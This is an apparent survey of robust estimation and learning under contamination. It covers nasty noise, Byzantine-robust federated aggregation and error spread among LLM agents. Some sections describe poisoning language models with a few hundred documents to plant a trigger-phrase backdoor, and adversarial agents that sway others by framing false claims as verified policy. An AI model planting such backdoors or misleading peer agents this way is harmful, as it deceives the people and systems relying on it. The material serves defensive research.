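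The adversary can do this only if it knows the direction of the clean reports' sum. When the true means are zero, a direction chosen in advance typically has a correlation of only about 1/√d with that direction, or 0.001 in the example. If there is a drift and an oblivious adversary knows its direction, the adversary can hide the drift by aiming its reports the opposite way. But this increases the variance along the direction of the total, and the test by Canonne and colleagues also checks that variance.

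When a receiver cleans the data, it can accidentally lose the benefit of the attacker not having seen that data. If the receiver examines all the reports before discarding suspicious ones, the bad reports can influence which clean reports it keeps. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data at random, using one part to set the rule for discarding reports, and applying the rule to the other part.

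They also show that an adaptive adversary who can only add reports forces the receiver to collect just as many. The gap therefore comes from the adversary seeing the data, not from its ability to remove clean reports.

But the gap appears to vanish for fast algorithms. The test that needs only 215,000 reports relies on a slow search. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that needs about a million reports against an adaptive adversary, and strong evidence that no fast test can work with fewer, even under Huber contamination. If so, a receiver with limited computing time would gain nothing here from keeping its data secret.

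### Malicious and nasty noise

For labelled examples, the informed attacker is called the nasty adversary. It also chooses which examples to corrupt, while the malicious adversary can corrupt only a random selection. A learner with unlimited computing time can keep its error to order ε against both, so Blanc and colleagues compare what fast learners can do in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

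If the learner has to work for every possible distribution of examples, malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. A fast learner with error rate e under malicious noise can be turned into a fast learner with an error rate of at most 1.01 × (e(1−ε) + ε) under nasty noise, where ε is the noise rate. For ε = 0.1, the best deterministic error rate under malicious noise is 11.1%, which gives a bound of 20.2% under nasty noise, just above the deterministic optimum of 20%.

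The proof handles the nasty adversary's two advantages separately. Removing true examples of its choice only changes the distribution, for example to email with fewer newsletters, and the learner already works on any distribution. Blanc and Valiant's theorem then covers the adversary's ability to see the data.

The situation is very different when the distribution is fixed and known. For any ratio r, however large, there is a learning problem in which a fast learner achieves high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate ε, but no fast learner can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

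In the problem that Blanc and colleagues construct, some examples spell out a secret key, with many examples for each bit. The labels of the other examples look random to anyone without the key. Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose to remove the true examples of a bit, but it can add copies with the opposite label. The same example then appears with both labels, 0 and 1. One of the labels must be false, so the learner treats the bit as missing. The key is encoded so that the learner can narrow it down to a short list even with many bits missing, then use the other examples to find the right key.

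Under nasty noise, the adversary can replace the true examples, leaving no contradiction that would reveal the tampering. The encoded key contains few enough 1s that the adversary can turn them all into 0s, which makes every key look the same. Its advantage here comes from removing true examples, since seeing the data could at most force the learner to collect polynomially more examples.

Some learners let contradictory examples cancel out, and so lose this clue. If such a learner is guaranteed to tolerate malicious noise at rate ε, it is also guaranteed to tolerate nasty noise at any rate below ε/2. The rate is halved because the malicious adversary needs two false copies of an example to reverse its label, one to cancel the true example and one to replace it, while the nasty adversary needs only one change.

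The problem is artificial and has no honest labelling errors. In ordinary data, two annotators who disagree about an email also produce a contradiction, so a contradiction shows that a label is wrong but not that anyone tampered with it.

### When there is no limit on what a report can contain

In one known task, whether the receiver can solve the problem depends on whether the attacker sees the data. The receiver has to estimate a whole distribution, knowing only that it belongs to a certain class. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, proved that if this is possible with clean data, it is still possible when an oblivious adversary adds false reports, with a final error of at most a constant times ε. Their method makes an estimate from each of many subsets of the data, at least one of which is clean, and picks the best one.

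*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) showed that this is no longer true if the adversary sees the data before adding to it. In the paper's example, each source has its own finite list of numbers. Most of the source's reports are blank, some give a random number from the list, and a very few give the list's position in a catalogue of all possible lists. With clean data, the receiver can identify the list by waiting for a report that gives its position.

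Suppose the source uses an extremely long list. The adversary looks at the numbers that have come up, finds a much shorter list that contains all of them, and adds reports with the shorter list's catalogue entry. If the source uses the shorter list, the adversary adds the long list's entry instead. In both cases, the receiver sees both entries and numbers that fit both lists. Even the shorter list is so long that numbers almost never repeat, so the receiver can't use repeats to tell which list the source uses.

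An oblivious adversary must choose the shorter list before seeing any numbers. If the source used the longer list, some of its numbers would almost certainly be missing from the shorter one, which would expose the false entry.

This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because the sample size the theorem requires grows with ln D. Here the adversary can add any of infinitely many catalogue entries, so D is infinite and the theorem gives no finite sample size. However many reports the receiver collects, there are lists long enough for the attack to work.

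If each report has a fixed length of b bits, D is at most 2^b and ln D is at most 0.69b, so the theorem applies. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived". For an adversary who can only delete reports, D is 2 even if the reports can take infinitely many values.

### How much secrecy protects

Deng and colleagues argue for keeping training data secret. If several hospitals train a model through a cryptographic protocol that hides their records from one another, a dishonest hospital may still know what patients are like in general. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from "security through obscurity", the discredited practice of relying on a secret method, because their attacker knows both the method and the distribution. Only the random draw of the data is secret, much like a cryptographic key.

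They also tested how much an attacker gains from seeing part of the data. In a simulation with 300 records and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw nothing needed far more false records on average than one who saw everything. The results were similar for the genes of 187 smokers with and without lung cancer. These data were so noisy that an attacker who saw half the records still couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene. Partial knowledge helped the attacker more with images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy.

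Blanc and Valiant's theorem leads them to nearly the opposite conclusion, that private data is not much more robust than public data. The two positions are compatible because Blanc and Valiant let the receiver collect polynomially more data. Blanc and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the Lasso would withstand the informed attack if it ran on a random subset of a larger sample. But researchers with 187 patients can't recruit 187⁴, or about 1.2 billion, so secrecy is most valuable when data are scarce.

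Keeping the data secret also doesn't help against attacks that require knowing only the method and the data's distribution, such as placing false prices just inside a filter's cut-off. A developer who trains on public web pages can't keep them secret, but can still hide which random subset it uses.

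## Training on shared data and shared updates

The methods described so far take one batch of reports and return one estimate, but systems that train a model together exchange reports thousands of times, and each round builds on the last. In federated learning, for example, 30 hospitals can train one diagnostic model without showing each other their patients' records. A server sends out the current model, and each hospital computes an update, which is the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the model's errors on that hospital's patients. The server averages the 30 updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version.

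A single hospital can move a plain average as far as it likes. The server can prevent this by replacing the average in every round with a robust aggregation rule, such as taking the median for each parameter. Another rule, Krum, picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging) assumes that at most f of the n workers are corrupted. It measures the variance of every group of n−f updates in the direction where that group varies most, and averages the group for which this variance is smallest. Like the filter, it relies on bad reports raising the variance, but it is much slower because there are about 30 million ways to choose 20 updates out of 30.

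### False data and false updates

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of corrupted worker. Under data poisoning, the worker runs the training program correctly but on false data, which it must choose before training starts. Under a Byzantine failure, the worker can send the server anything, and may see everyone else's updates first. Earlier work had found that the two do about equal damage to how well the model fits the honest training data. Boudou and colleagues showed that they differ in their effect on how well the model handles new data.

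The paper measures this through stability. A training method is stable if replacing one honest training example hardly changes the trained model's loss (its penalty for errors) on any input. An unstable method can fit its training data much better than it fits new data.

With no corrupted workers and m examples per worker, the loss of stability is proportional to 1/(nm). For 30 hospitals with 1,000 records each, 1/(nm) is about 0.00003. Corrupting f of the n workers adds a far larger term. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, this term is of order f/(n−f) if only the workers' data are corrupted. If the corrupted workers can send anything, it is of order √(f/(n−f)), provided f is at least n/3 and not too close to n/2. Near n/2, it grows at least as fast as √(f/(n−2f)). The table gives these expressions for 30 workers, without their constant factors.

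| Corrupted workers | Only their data are false | They can send anything | What the last figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | Upper bound |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Correct order |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.6 | Lower bound |

Part of the proof uses a model with a single parameter. Suppose genuine data can only produce updates between −1 and 1. Ten honest workers send −1 and ten send 1, so the honest average is 0. The ten corrupted workers send 2. The 20 honest updates have a variance of 1, but the ten corrupted updates and the ten honest updates of 1 together have a variance of only 0.25. SMEA therefore picks that group and moves the parameter by 1.5.

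Now suppose one patient's record changes, which slightly lowers one hospital's update. The corrupted workers detect this and all send an enormous number instead. SMEA drops those numbers, averages the 20 honest updates and hardly moves the parameter, so a change to a single record has changed the result of every round.

Workers that only have false data can't do this. The training program still computes their updates, so each update stays between −1 and 1, and their data can't change in response to what other workers send. Changing one record can still make SMEA keep different workers. But at most ten of the 20 it keeps can be swapped, and each swap changes the total by at most 2, so the average moves by at most 1.

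When fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted, this construction no longer works, and nobody has proved that Byzantine failures are worse than poisoning by more than a constant factor. With three corrupted workers out of 30, the true figure for Byzantine failures could be anywhere from the order of 0.11 to the order of 0.33. The lower bound holds because a Byzantine worker can always imitate a poisoned one. In a simulation with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that a Byzantine attack did more damage than the worst possible poisoning for every number of corrupted workers from one to seven.

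Byzantine failures and data poisoning differ in what a worker can change, regardless of motive. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a hardware fault that reverses the sign of a worker's updates, which is a Byzantine failure although nobody intended it. A clinic that deliberately mislabels its scans but runs the training program correctly is only poisoning data. Motive does affect how likely the worst case is, since a broken machine won't watch for one changed record and react to it.

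The server can limit what workers can change even if it doesn't know their motives. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a hospital prove its update came from data it had committed to beforehand, without revealing the data. A broken or hostile worker, which could otherwise send any update, would then be limited to using false data. The server would still need a robust rule to handle that data.

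### When honest workers differ

A children's hospital will send updates unlike those of other hospitals, and so may a hospital with corrupted data. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server should keep the children's hospital, which is a valuable source of specialised data, and ignore the hospital with corrupted data, but it can't tell them apart.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and its best value is 0 for 90 of 100 hospitals and 10 for the rest. If every hospital is honest, the best compromise is 1, the average. If the ten unusual hospitals are corrupted, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates either way, no matter how many rounds it trains, so any value it picks will be at least 0.5 from the right one in one of the two cases.

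Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest worker's update and the average honest update. At the best value of the parameters, the average honest update is zero. If a fraction ε of workers is corrupted, no training method can guarantee that the squared length of the average honest update falls below order εζ². In the example, ζ is 3 and ε is 0.1, so no method can guarantee a length below about √0.1 × 3 = 0.95, up to a constant factor. The same √ε limits mean estimation when the receiver knows only the variance of clean reports, but here differences between hospitals replace random spread.

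The limit disappears if one model can fit every honest worker's data. Honest updates then shrink towards zero as training goes on, and false ones become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum in this case if ε is small enough, and argue that large neural networks can typically fit all the honest workers' data. No network can do so if two hospitals give identical scans different labels, as hospitals with different diagnostic standards might.

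In other cases, differences between honest workers lower the breakdown point below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show this in *Robust Distributed Learning*, using a broader measure of these differences that covers ordinary least-squares regression, which earlier theory had left out.

### Robust rules that do worse than the average

Many robust rules lose accuracy when honest workers differ, even if no worker is corrupted. If, of 21 honest workers, 11 hold the value −1 and ten hold +1, the mean is about −0.05 but the median is −1, so using the median discards the values of almost half the workers.

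Karimireddy and colleagues tested this by training a model to recognise handwritten digits. In one version, every worker had a mixture of digits, and in another, the digits were divided up so that some workers had mostly 0s and others mostly 7s. The first two columns give the accuracy with 20 honest workers when some digits were much rarer than others. In the last column, the digits were equally common, and five of the 25 workers were corrupted and copied the updates of one honest worker.

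| Rule | Mixed digits, no attack | Divided digits, no attack | Divided digits, five copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

With divided digits and no attack, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Copying made things worse, because it made the copied worker's digits seem more common than they were. No filter could have caught the copies by their values, since each was identical to an honest update. Centred clipping did much better. It keeps every update but shortens any that lies too far from an initial guess, so unusual workers still have some influence. However, the right cutoff depends on how much honest workers differ, which the server may not know.

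Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than the individual updates do. With groups of two, the accuracy of the median on divided digits rose from 80.4% to 95.6% without an attack and from 64.3% to 78.6% with copying.

With bucketing, however, one corrupted worker can spoil a whole group. If ten of 30 workers are corrupted and the server pairs them at random, up to ten of the 15 pairs, a majority, may contain a corrupted worker. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round, whatever the group size, and that an attacker can do the most damage in the rounds where it fails. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, first replaces each update with an average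 of those closest to it. In the paper's experiments, this consistently gave smaller errors than bucketing.

If corrupted workers can change only their labels, a robust rule may not be needed. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when honest workers' data differ enough, the plain mean has the smallest possible error, up to a constant factor. False labels can change an update only by a limited amount, so a few mislabelling workers can't move the mean far. A robust rule protects against much larger changes than these workers can make, and may discard honest updates as a result.

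### Which honest workers lose out

A robust rule may exclude the workers that the model serves worst. Some systems try to help these workers by multiplying each worker's update by its current loss, which gives those with high losses more influence. An honest worker with a loss of 3 and an ordinary update then sends the same weighted update as a worker with a loss of 1 that has secretly tripled its update.

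*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server can't tell honest workers from attackers by the size of their updates. In its method, the server uses a small set of trusted examples, 20 of each kind, to compute the update each kind would produce. It accepts any update that is a mixture of these, even if the mixture is unusual, and treats an update that no mixture could produce as suspect. In tests on four datasets, the method rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from workers with high losses. On a set of photographs, it kept accuracy at 74% under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 44% for the best alternative.

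The improvement comes from the trusted examples, which give the server information that the updates alone can't provide. The method's guarantees also assume that each kind of example looks much the same at every honest worker. If one hospital's scanner produces unusual images, that hospital's updates may not fit any mixture.

Screening by distance can also miss attacks on minorities. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who keep the model's overall accuracy close to normal and change only how it treats different groups of people. Their updates are within the usual range, so Krum and median-based rules can accept them. The same rule can therefore exclude an honest minority and let through an attack on it.

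Most of these experiments divide standard datasets among 20 to 100 simulated workers, whereas real medical collaborations may involve only a few hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026) examines robust rules on real hospital data. Rules such as Krum need a minimum number of honest neighbours. With five hospitals and one corrupted, Krum scores each update by its distance to just two others. If the server weights hospitals by their number of records, the breakdown point is a share of the records rather than of the hospitals, so a hospital with 60% of the records could control a weighted median alone.

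The paper also distinguishes two ways a corrupted hospital can lower accuracy. If a large hospital starts sending false updates, those updates make the model less accurate, and so does the loss of the hospital's honest data. Even a perfect defence can't restore that data, so comparing the result with a model trained on every hospital's honest data exaggerates the attack's effect.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

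Language models learn from shared text rather than shared updates. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to poison this text by adding to it, but normally can't change the training program or delete other people's pages.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents such an attacker would need. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They intended these documents to teach the models a simple hidden behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

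The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the result changed little even though the contamination rate fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

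The experiment covered only simple behaviours and didn't test whether they survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related behaviour. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a more complex behaviour could survive later clean training and leave ordinary benchmark scores unchanged. That behaviour required far more poisoned material, with strong effects at 0.1% of the text but only weak ones at 2,500 documents, so the figure of 250 is not a general threshold.

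### Random noise in the same kind of text

Language models tolerate much higher rates of random noise. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random strings of tokens (word fragments). The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise.

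Ru and colleagues describe the mixture with Huber's contamination model, but also assume that noise and clean text never share a context. A model may learn something about how one random string follows another, but such strings don't appear in ordinary text, so this does little harm there. Huber's model alone leads to much more pessimistic results because it allows bad data that closely resemble clean data.

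A small rise in loss doesn't mean the model is undamaged. When Ru and colleagues drew the 5% noise from a narrower range of tokens, the loss on clean text rose less than with evenly spread noise. But the average accuracy of simple linear classifiers built on the model fell from 71.2% to 69.8%. Slightly more complex classifiers showed no such drop.

Noise that uses only a few different tokens can also make training fail altogether. For *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into text for models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Sometimes the loss shot up and didn't recover. This was more likely when the noise used fewer different tokens, as real noise often does. Computer-generated identifiers, for example, contain only digits and a few letters. Failures also became more common with more noise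 and with larger models, especially those with more layers. In the worst case, a 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. None of the comparison runs on clean text failed.

These results qualify the reassuring ones from GPT-2, but a failed run is obvious to the developer. Developers can also make training more tolerant of noise. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, briefly trained models on artificial sequences with a simple structure before training them on ordinary text. With 15% noise, a model with a billion parameters needed 49% less ordinary text to reach the same loss. The models had gradually learned to give less attention to connections between noisy tokens.

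Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how average quality on clean text declines as the contamination rate, ε, rises. Standard smooth models of learning predict that the damage grows like ε², so halving the contamination rate would cut the damage to a quarter. They found instead that it grows as a non-integer power of ε that varies with model size and training length. They propose that this is because models learn much of what they know from rare examples, so there's no clean cutoff between useful rare examples and contamination. They did not measure whether hidden behaviours succeed.

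### Why a bound on average error doesn't help

At first sight, 250 documents succeeding at a rate of 0.00016% seems to contradict the theory of robust estimation, in which the damage shrinks with ε. A small regression shows why it doesn't. Suppose a learner fits

y = βx + γt,

where t is 1 if a document contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The phrase never appears in clean documents, so they contain no information about γ. If it appears in 250 poisoned documents, least squares estimates γ from those alone. If their y values scatter with standard deviation σ, the estimate will typically be within σ/√250, or about 0.06σ, of whatever value the attacker wanted. It makes no difference whether there are a million clean documents or a billion. The estimate of β, which determines the output for every ordinary document, hardly changes.

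Language models are far more complicated, but this is a plausible reason why the number of contaminated documents matters more than their fraction of the data. Among documents that contain the phrase, the contamination rate is 100%. Random noise does little harm because it rarely shares a context with clean text. The same separation makes a hidden behaviour easy to plant, since no clean text contradicts it. But an attacker can later give the model the phrase, whereas random noise won't normally appear in a user's request.

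The guarantees from mean estimation and classification still hold, but they limit only average error. Under nasty noise, for example, the best deterministic rule can guarantee an error rate of 2ε. At the largest model's contamination rate, that is about three inputs in a million. If the attacker's phrase appears in one request in a billion, the model can fail on every such request and stay well within that limit.

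A filter based on variance has the same weakness. At that contamination rate, the poisoned documents' updates could all lie 250σ from the rest in one direction and raise the variance in that direction by only about 10%. Measuring each update's total distance from the mean wouldn't expose them either. If all 13 billion parameters varied equally and independently, a clean update would typically be about 114,000σ from the mean.

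Ignoring any pattern that appears in only a few hundred documents could protect a learner, but it could also keep it from learning about a rare disease, which may appear in just as few. Guo and colleagues note that automated filters already risk confusing useful rare documents with low-quality text. As with the children's hospital, the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether an unusual source is worth learning from.

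## Agents that exchange answers

Answers in ordinary language have no natural average. If five agents report the price of a part, the receiver can take the median. If it asks them why a delivery is late, one may say that the port closed, another that customs held the shipment and a third that nobody placed the order, and these answers have no median. The receiver can count votes when there are only a few possible answers. Otherwise, some agent has to read the answers and decide which to believe.

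Unlike a filter, an agent that can read solutions can check their calculations, so it can accept one correct solution over six wrong ones. The limit of one half on bad reports doesn't apply when the receiver can verify answers itself.

But when agents read each other's answers, one may adopt another's mistake and pass it on, whereas one thermometer's reading doesn't affect another's. Agents often run on the same or similar language models, so they may also make the same mistake without any contact.

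### Faulty and adversarial agents

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, define two kinds of unreliable agent. A faulty agent follows the agreed procedure but gives wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent departs from the procedure, for example by telling different neighbours different things. Because other agents can't tell the two apart, the method treats both as Byzantine, a term also used for workers that misbehave in shared training. Faulty agents still take part in the method, though, and may correct themselves.

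The method works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives from them.
3. Of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers alongside their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

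The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 (six times in the experiments). F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects any agent to have.

If a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, counting its own. The agent keeps an answer that scores below its own only after dropping F others that scored no higher than that one. Of these F + 1 answers, the kept one and the F dropped ones, at least one came from a reliable agent.

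This guarantee applies to the scores agents give answers and doesn't ensure that the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident faulty agent may give correct answers low scores, drop them and stay wrong.

They compared their method with one from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. Each test set F to 3 and used seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one adversarial. The adversary repeated answers from a weak model and always reported full confidence. The table gives accuracy before and after the exchange when every agent could read every other agent's answers.

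| | Agents score answers themselves | Agents trust reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all seven agents | 53.7% → 54.1% | 52.7% → 42.3% |
| Mathematics, strong agents | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| Mathematics, weak agents | 26% → 34% | 23% → 49% |
| Commonsense, all seven agents | 69.5% → 69.5% | 69.0% → 14.3% |
| Commonsense, strong agents | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| Commonsense, weak agents | 77% → 80% | 72% → 17% |

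The averages for all seven agents include the adversary, which was always wrong. The weak agents improved with the new method, but the strong ones would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. The tests were small, with 100 mathematics problems and 30 commonsense questions.

Most of the models were old. For mathematics, the strong agents used GPT-4o mini (2024) and the weak ones used GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023). For commonsense questions, the strong agents used GPT-5 (2025) and the weak ones used GPT-4o (2024). A further test put four agents running the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries on mathematics competition problems. All four agents solved every problem before exchanging answers. Afterwards, their accuracy was 93% with the new method and 10% with the method that trusts reported confidence.

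The adversary in these tests didn't write answers designed to score well. An attacker who knows how agents score answers could do that.

Agents may also fail to agree on anything. In classical theory, deterministic agents that can all contact one another have a procedure that guarantees agreement if and only if there are at least 3B + 1 agents, where B is the number that misbehave. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two that misbehave. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when the number misbehaving is well within this limit. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could settle on a number when none of them had a preference. Agreement was unreliable even without an adversary and became less reliable in larger groups. Most failures were stalled or timed-out discussions rather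 than agreement on a corrupted value.

### How one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how an error passes between agents. If k neighbours hold the error and each has a probability β of passing it on in a given round, an agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1−β)^k.

For a decentralised group, the estimated chance that one neighbour passes on the error (β) was 37%. With three neighbours that hold the error, the chance that at least one passes it on is 75%. An agent that held the error had only about a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round.

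The three neighbours may all have copied the error from one source, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that agreement can overstate the evidence when agents share models, context or sources.

To test how errors spread, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In five of six popular software frameworks, the error reached every agent, even in some groups that included a reviewer. The starting point also mattered in a framework called LangGraph, where an error that began with the coordinating agent reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them.

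The paper uses the same equations for spontaneous errors and for an adversary's false claims, but an adversary can choose how a claim is worded and where it starts. In tests with LangChain, another framework, a plainly stated false claim affected the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it affected the result in 85% to 97% of runs. An honest error can carry the same authority, for example if it comes from an outdated policy document.

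### Lost messages and damaged models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied communication faults with no attacker involved. They ran agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, and dropped or delayed messages, removed parts of them, altered their content or replayed old ones. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The figure was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, since an incomplete message can still look normal. When a message handing over evidence never arrived, which is easy to notice, no failure was silent.

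When the worker's evidence reached the deciding agent by two routes, the agents completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% in the two arrangements with a single route. The second route raised success by about 66 percentage points when the first lost the evidence, but made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the routes split. Forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence didn't help either. The agents had to collect the evidence again or get it by a route the fault hadn't reached.

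Hardware faults can also damage the model itself. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran agents 6,814 times. In more than 4,300 of those runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model parameter, as a memory fault might. The model Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at controlling household devices fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. But its output across the study's three sets of tasks was 38% longer, mostly because some damaged models repeated a single token until they reached a limit.

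Agents never recovered from this endless repetition. When they issued a malformed command, they still completed the task in 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Some noticed that the command had changed nothing and sent a corrected one.

A few faults produced fluent, valid actions with the wrong content, such as an incorrect number. The form of such an action doesn't reveal that a random fault caused it. One fault also raised the success rate of prompt injection through hidden instructions from 31% to 43%, while the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The average fault hardly changed the attack success rate.

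In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested agents that were wrong more persistently. They either rewrote one agent's instructions to make it produce hard-to-spot errors or inserted errors into its messages. They used the same tests to represent both clumsy and malicious agents. Across four kinds of task and six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, average scores out of 100 fell by 5.5 points when a senior agent compared several answers, 10.5 when agents talked as equals and 23.7 when they passed work along a chain.

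Hierarchies did best in Huang and colleagues' study, but Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy did as badly as a chain. This is probably because the senior agent receives several versions of an answer in Huang and colleagues' systems, but depends on evidence from a single worker in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy.

Huang and colleagues also tested two safeguards. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector to check and correct all messages. In one coding system, the faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two safeguards together raised it to 75.0. Agents were easy to mislead in other ways, though. In one example, they accepted faulty code after someone wrote in a comment that the bug had been corrected.

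### Five agents and one vote

Safeguards that compare agents' answers work best when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each honest agent is wrong 20% of the time, and the receiver takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three agents are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Now suppose one of the five is an adversary that always gives the wrong answer. Two errors among the four honest agents are then enough to make the majority wrong, and the chance of that is

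1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 18%.

If there is no adversary but all five honest agents are wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, which is slightly worse than with the adversary. None of the usual contamination models covers the case where every report on a question is wrong.

The difference grows with the number of agents. With 25 agents making independent errors, the majority is wrong 0.04% of the time. If five of the 25 are adversaries, the majority is wrong 3.2% of the time. If all 25 are honest but make the same errors, it is still wrong 20% of the time.

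Real agents fall between full independence and identical errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. In the simplest version of their model, each agent's judgment depends on

√ρ × W + √(1−ρ) × V,

where W is random but the same for every agent and V is random and separate for each. An agent errs when this sum passes a threshold, set here so that it happens 20% of the time. Adding agents averages out V but not W. For an unlimited number of agents, the majority is wrong with probability

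Φ(−Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Li and Hai found that ρ averaged about 0.6 between models from different families whose parameters are public. The table applies this model to the example.

| Honest agents' errors | Five honest agents | Four honest, one adversary | Unlimited honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 5.8% | 18% | 0% |
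| Correlated (ρ = 0.6) | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The adversary makes no difference in the last row because the four honest agents always agree and outvote it. It does the most damage when the honest agents' errors are independent, because it can then decide a split vote.

Asking one model repeatedly is close to the case in the table's last row. Li and Hai found a median ρ of 1.00 between repeated votes from the same model, and taking the majority of three such votes hardly helped.

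### How similar different models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

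Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed such similarity as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, this number is

k / (1 + (k−1)r).

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five judges to about two. This correlation is between right-or-wrong results and is usually lower than ρ in Li and Hai's model. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), but would have reached about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

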